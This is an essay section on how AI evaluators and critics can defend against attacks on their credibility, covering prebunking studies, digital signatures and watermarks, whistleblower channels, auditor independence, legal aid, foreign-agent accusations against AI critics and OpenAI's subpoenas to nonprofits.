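A defense against attacks on trust should help honest institutions more than dishonest ones. An advertising campaign that made people trust every AI company more would not do this, and neither would a lesson that taught them to doubt every leak. Nobody seems to have tested a defense during a real attack on an AI evaluator, so most of the evidence comes from other areas, including climate science, news headlines and pollution audits.

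### Warnings and corrections

Psychologists have tried to protect people by "prebunking", which means warning them that someone may try to mislead them and explaining the trick beforehand. Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested this with the Oregon Petition in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017). They asked 2,167 Americans what share of climate scientists think humans are causing global warming, before and after showing them different messages. People who read only that 97% of climate scientists agree raised their estimates by about 20 percentage points. People who also saw the petition ended up roughly where they started. A general warning about politically motivated groups preserved about 6 points of the gain. A detailed warning, which explained that few signers knew about climate science and that some names were fake, preserved about 13.

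The participants answered within minutes, and the detailed warning addressed the exact petition they were about to see. An evaluator rarely knows which accusation is coming. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) instead made short videos about general techniques, such as scapegoating and personal attacks, and ran some of them as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day, 22,632 people answered a one-question quiz. Those who had seen a video recognized the technique about 5% more often, which is a small gain from inexpensive advertising. The quiz didn't measure whether they would believe a smear that used the technique.

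In a tougher trial, prebunking gave people little protection against real climate disinformation. Tobia Spampatti and colleagues (2024) gave 6,816 people in 12 countries one of six kinds of prebunking or none, then showed them the disinformation. Any benefit also fades. In five experiments with more than 11,000 people, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues (2025) found that text or video warnings could work for about a month, while the effects of online games wore off sooner. Reminders helped, so an institution facing a years-long campaign would have to keep repeating its warnings.

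Prebunking can also make people doubt things that are true. When Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalyzed studies of prebunking games, they found that players became more likely to call any headline false but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. People who had learned to suspect leaks in this way would be more likely to dismiss a true one, which would help a company with something to hide.

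People can also remember a correction made after the fact and still rely on the claim it corrected. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read that a warehouse fire had started near a closet full of paint and gas cylinders, and later that the closet had been empty. Many remembered the correction but still blamed the paint when asked about the thick smoke. They blamed the paint less if they had also read about another cause, such as arson. An evaluator accused of hiding a result should therefore explain what happened to it, because a denial alone gives people no other explanation to replace the accusation.

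A smear may lower people's opinion of its target even when they accept the correction. Emily Thorson (2016) told participants that an invented politician had taken money from a convicted felon, then immediately told them the story was false. They believed the correction but still liked the politician less than people who had never heard the accusation did.

Nadia Brashier and colleagues (2021) tested when corrections work best by showing 2,683 people true and false headlines, with a "true" or "false" label before, during or after each one. A week later, labels shown after the headlines had reduced mistakes by 25%, compared with 9% for labels shown during and 6% for labels shown before. The labels lacked the explanation that good prebunking includes, so the result doesn't rule out advance warnings. But it suggests that an institution with little money should spend it on fast, specific corrections.

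### Signatures, credentials and watermarks

A digital signature lets anyone check who issued a file. The issuer's software uses a secret key to compute a code from the file, and readers use a matching public key to check the code against the file. If someone changes a single word, the check fails. If METR signed every report, readers would have good reason to reject an unsigned "METR report" or an altered copy, though a valid signature would not show that a report's findings were correct.

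Signatures can't expose a forged leak in the same way. Companies don't sign internal memos for public release, so a genuine leaked memo and a forged one would both arrive unsigned. Since the missing signature is equally likely either way, by Bayes' rule it shouldn't change a reader's belief about whether the memo is real. A company that cites it as proof of forgery is making a bad argument, though it might persuade people.

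Email is a partial exception because most mail servers automatically sign outgoing messages. In 2022 two security experts working for The Washington Post examined about 129,000 emails on a copy of Hunter Biden's laptop drive and used these signatures to verify roughly 22,000 of them. They couldn't conclude that the others were fake. Signatures help against a tainted leak because an edited email no longer matches its signature, but they can't verify screenshots. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, has argued that Google should publish its old signing keys so that thieves can't prove stolen emails are real. That would protect hacking victims, but reporters would lose a way to verify leaked emails.

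Content Credentials attach a signed record to pictures and videos of how the file was made and edited. Websites often strip this record out. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with its credentials intact to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, in a notice in the description. Signing can also fail. Nikon revoked its cameras' certificates in 2025 after a photographer got a camera to sign an image it had not taken.

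Watermarks are part of the content, so they survive copying better than signatures do, as the fake Uber Eats badge showed. But some generators don't add watermarks, and rewriting a watermarked text usually weakens the mark, so a missing watermark is no better evidence of the content's origin than a missing signature.

### Verifying a whistleblower without exposing them

Since software can't identify most forged leaks, someone has to check the source. This helped Platformer with the delivery hoax, whose source disappeared when Casey Newton insisted on a name. Other reporters had apparently asked him to identify himself too, since he complained that most other news organizations had wanted more personal information than he would risk giving. But a frightened employee with a true story might also have disappeared when pressed for a name.

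An intermediary can lower this risk by learning the source's name and keeping it from everyone else. A lawyer can confirm that a client works at an AI company, and in most cases can't be made to reveal what the client said. Psst.org, a nonprofit for technology workers, offers an encrypted online safe where they can leave information. Its lawyers look for other people with the same concern, so that nobody has to come forward alone. Two employees who independently describe the same problem are much better evidence than one, but a forger could open two accounts, so this works only if someone confirms that both people work at the company. None of these services seems to have published how many false reports it receives or catches, so their accuracy is unknown. They also depend on their reputations, which a single undetected forgery would damage.

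The law protects some AI staff who speak up. California's SB 53 covers employees who work on catastrophic risks when they report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not when they go to a journalist. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. California's older whistleblower law covers more workers, but mainly for reporting violations of the law, and much dangerous conduct in AI is legal. In the European Union, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 and can extend to public disclosure when official channels fail. The EU's AI Office has also run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. As in aviation, staff will use such channels only if they expect their names to stay secret.

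### Independence that outsiders can check

The best evidence on how to make inspectors honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, much as AI companies choose their evaluators. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. In about half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers recheck some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accuracy.

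Under the old system, auditors reported that many factories were just within the legal pollution limit when they were over it. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to do this, and their factories went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show which mattered most. Checking smoke is simpler than judging whether an AI model is dangerous, because a second engineer can repeat the measurement the next day. But the new system didn't require auditors to have no friends in the industry, which is encouraging for a field as small as AI evaluation.

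Disclosing a conflict of interest is easier than removing it but may work less well. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed how much money was in a jar of coins, with advice from others who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated even more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers didn't discount the advice enough and ended up worse off than without the disclosure. METR should still publish its funding, because critics can't judge that funding otherwise, but publishing it doesn't remove the money's influence.

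Rules can limit some conflicts of interest directly. After the Enron scandal, Congress required the partner in charge of a company's audit to step aside after five years. It also made members of an audit team wait a year before taking a top financial job at the company. Comparable rules for AI evaluators would address part of Gyges's complaint about METR, but they could discourage the few people with the right skills from becoming evaluators.

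Another safeguard is to have several evaluators repeat the same test. If two evaluators each have a 20% chance of missing a danger and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 4% of the time, but the chance stays at 20% if they share a flawed method. Government institutes from the US, the UK and Singapore jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 in late 2024, partly to learn how small differences in method change the results. They could do this because anyone could download the model. For an unreleased model, the developer would have to give every evaluator access, and an attacker could still claim that the evaluators were not independent of each other.

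Redactions need rules too, and American freedom of information law offers a model. Since a 1973 court case, an agency that withholds documents has usually had to list them and justify each omission, and a judge can read the originals in private. An AI company could similarly give a reason for each redaction and let an outsider it didn't choose read the full text. METR's list of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss is a partial step toward this. But judges tend to defer to the government on national security, and an outsider who isn't an expert might defer to an AI company on what would help its rivals.

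### Help for attacked researchers

Scott Mandia and Joshua Wolfe set up the Climate Science Legal Defense Fund in 2011 to help pay Michael Mann's legal bills. It now gives climate scientists free legal advice and publishes guides on subjects such as records requests and harassment. A scientist who gets a threatening letter can quickly learn which demands are lawful, which should reduce the temptation to delete emails or stop writing things down. Nobody has compared scientists who had this help with similar ones who didn't, so its effect on their work hasn't been measured.

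Some US states also let defendants quickly end weak lawsuits over public speech. In 2024 a federal judge used California's law to dismiss most of X's case against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had published critical research on the platform. The judge wrote that the suit was about punishing speech. But such laws don't stop a congressional subpoena like the one Stanford faced. Confidentiality agreements may also prevent AI evaluators from answering an accusation publicly. Evaluators could negotiate a right of reply before starting work, when the company still wants something from them.

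### Treating critics as foreign agents

Every defense described so far assumes that the attack is real, but a government or company can also invent one by describing honest critics as part of a disinformation campaign. This false accusation is itself an attack on the critics' reputations, and real foreign operations make it more believable.

On September 16, 2026, the US Justice Department issued a notice about people who work for foreign interests without declaring it. The law firm Wiley explained the notice that day in *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*. The notice concerns two laws. The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people to register if they do political work in the United States for a foreign government, company or individual. Section 951 of the criminal code punishes agents of foreign governments who don't notify the attorney general,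 and prosecutors mostly use it in cases resembling espionage. The department said it wanted to stop foreign governments from illegally influencing public debate through "undisclosed agents, intermediaries, false affiliations, covert funding" and other deception. It also acknowledged First Amendment protections.

Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents*, reported the notice as a threat to people who oppose AI and data centers. He writes that it required anyone furthering a foreign power's "goals" in public, even at a demonstration, to notify the government or risk prosecution. His description is broader than the passage Wiley quotes, which applies the duty to a person who acts "as an agent of a foreign principal or foreign government". Under FARA, this means acting at a foreign principal's order or request, or under its direction or control. Someone who opposes a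 data center because of their electricity bill isn't an agent, even if the result would benefit China.

Klippenstein concedes that the notice identifies no specific protests, and he infers its target from the timing. Two days earlier, President Trump had posted that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that only China was happy about, and warned "Traitors, and Leakers, BEWARE!" Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement's *The First Amendment belongs to the people, not to the U.S. government* (2026) instead took the notice as an attack on protests against the war with Iran and the blockade of Cuba. The notice was probably not written with AI alone in mind, and Klippenstein's evidence about it is much weaker than his evidence about the president's posts. He doesn't report that prosecutors had charged any AI critic.

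OpenAI and X both found covert accounts, probably Chinese, posting about data centers, so the government has something to investigate. In a June letter, Cotton (2026), who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department to investigate a network of foreign actors that he said was led by the Chinese Communist Party. According to Klippenstein, Cotton's main example was Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai who funds left-wing nonprofits. Cotton also wrote that Americans "certainly have valid concerns" about energy costs and natural resources. In July, Rep. Gooden's office (2026) published a letter asking whether groups working on AI were properly disclosing money connected to adversarial governments, which is a fair question because it can be checked against documents.

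The accusations are less fair when they combine hidden propaganda with ordinary donations. The Bitcoin Policy Institute (2026), an advocacy group, lists three sources of foreign influence behind what it calls the anti-AI campaign: Chinese state media, Singham's network and "foreign-billionaire dark money". Listing them together makes them look like one effort, but a foreign billionaire who worries about AI may have no connection to Beijing.

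*Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy* (Capeloto, 2024) describes a letter in which Senator Ted Cruz accused European AI policy organizations, including the British nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI, of avoiding registration under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. Many AI safety groups have staff, donors or partners in several countries, so an official who wanted to harass one could probably find a foreign connection to ask about.

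A conviction would be harder to get. The lawyers quoted by Fox News point out that defendants can often invoke the First Amendment and that prosecutors must prove a defendant knew they were breaking the law. The Justice Department had also moved away from such cases, closing its foreign influence task force and limiting criminal charges to conduct resembling espionage, according to Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026). But people may stop speaking long before a trial. ICNL, a center that studies laws affecting nonprofits, argues in *Foreign Agents Registration Act* that the act is too broad and that officials have used it against nonprofits and activists.

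The closest historical case also involved people warning about a dangerous technology. In 1950 the writer W.E.B. Du Bois and others founded the Peace Information Center to campaign for a ban on nuclear weapons. According to FARA.us, a website about the Foreign Agents Registration Act, prosecutors indicted the center and five of its officers in 1951 for failing to register as foreign agents. The judge acquitted them that November because the government had not shown that they worked for a foreign principal, but the center had closed long before then.

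Surveillance could also discourage critics. Sledge and Biddle (2026) obtained a document, described in *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI*, showing that police were searching social media for posts against AI data centers. Police have good reason to look for threats of violence, but opposing a data center is not a threat. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) reports that AI industry groups had spent months lobbying to let companies and federal agencies exchange more information about US citizens. Companies might need some of this information to stop hackers, but without clear limits they could also pass on the names of people who had only criticized them.

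### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Companies can use legal powers in a similar way. In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to NBC News. Nathan Calvin of Encode said a sheriff's deputy came to his home one evening in August to deliver one. In it, OpenAI demanded his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was then supporting SB 53, and Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, who also received a subpoena, said insurers then refused to cover his group.

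Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups and whether they were working with Musk. He said that subpoenas are normal in a lawsuit and that deputies often deliver them. OpenAI had some reason to ask, since Musk owns a competitor and could have benefited from a campaign that looked independent. But Calvin and Johnston both said Musk didn't fund them, and OpenAI's interest in Musk's money doesn't explain why it demanded Calvin's messages about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on mission alignment, wrote publicly that the affair "doesn't seem great".

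OpenAI didn't have to prove anything about the groups before imposing this expense on them. Its lawyers may simply have asked for as much as they could, as lawyers often do, but the effect on a small nonprofit is much the same.

### Answering the claim first

Anyone accused should answer the claim before discussing the accuser. If fake accounts attacked METR over its free computing credits, METR should first confirm that it uses the credits and explain how it limits the influence of the companies that provide them. It could then publish what it knew about the accounts. Barnes and colleagues' experiment suggests that an accusation about money is too damaging to leave unanswered.

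An institution should allege a campaign only if it can publish evidence that others can check, such as payment records, copied text or links between accounts. Agreement between critics, a shared donor or a benefit to a rival country isn't enough. The institution should also say how many people saw the material, and distinguish the people who ran the operation from those who sincerely hold the same view. OpenAI's report on the "Data Center Bandwagon" accounts largely met this standard, but Trump's posts about a conspiracy did not. The same standard applies to safety advocates who blame the industry for a backlash.

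The Justice Department set itself a similar rule in a policy announced in 2018. According to MeriTalk, the department would expose foreign influence operations only in ways that were politically neutral, respected the First Amendment and maintained public trust. The policy also provided for warning an operation's "unwitting targets", which treats people who unknowingly repeat foreign propaganda as victims instead of suspects.

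This rule has drawbacks. An attacker can invent accusations faster than a small evaluator can answer them, so the evaluator may have to reply only to those that are spreading or that its partners ask about. Some evidence of a campaign also has to stay private, because publishing it would expose a source or show the operators how they were caught. The institution could let an independent group such as Citizen Lab examine that evidence and publish its own conclusion. Until then, the institution can show why an accusation is false without claiming to know who is behind it.
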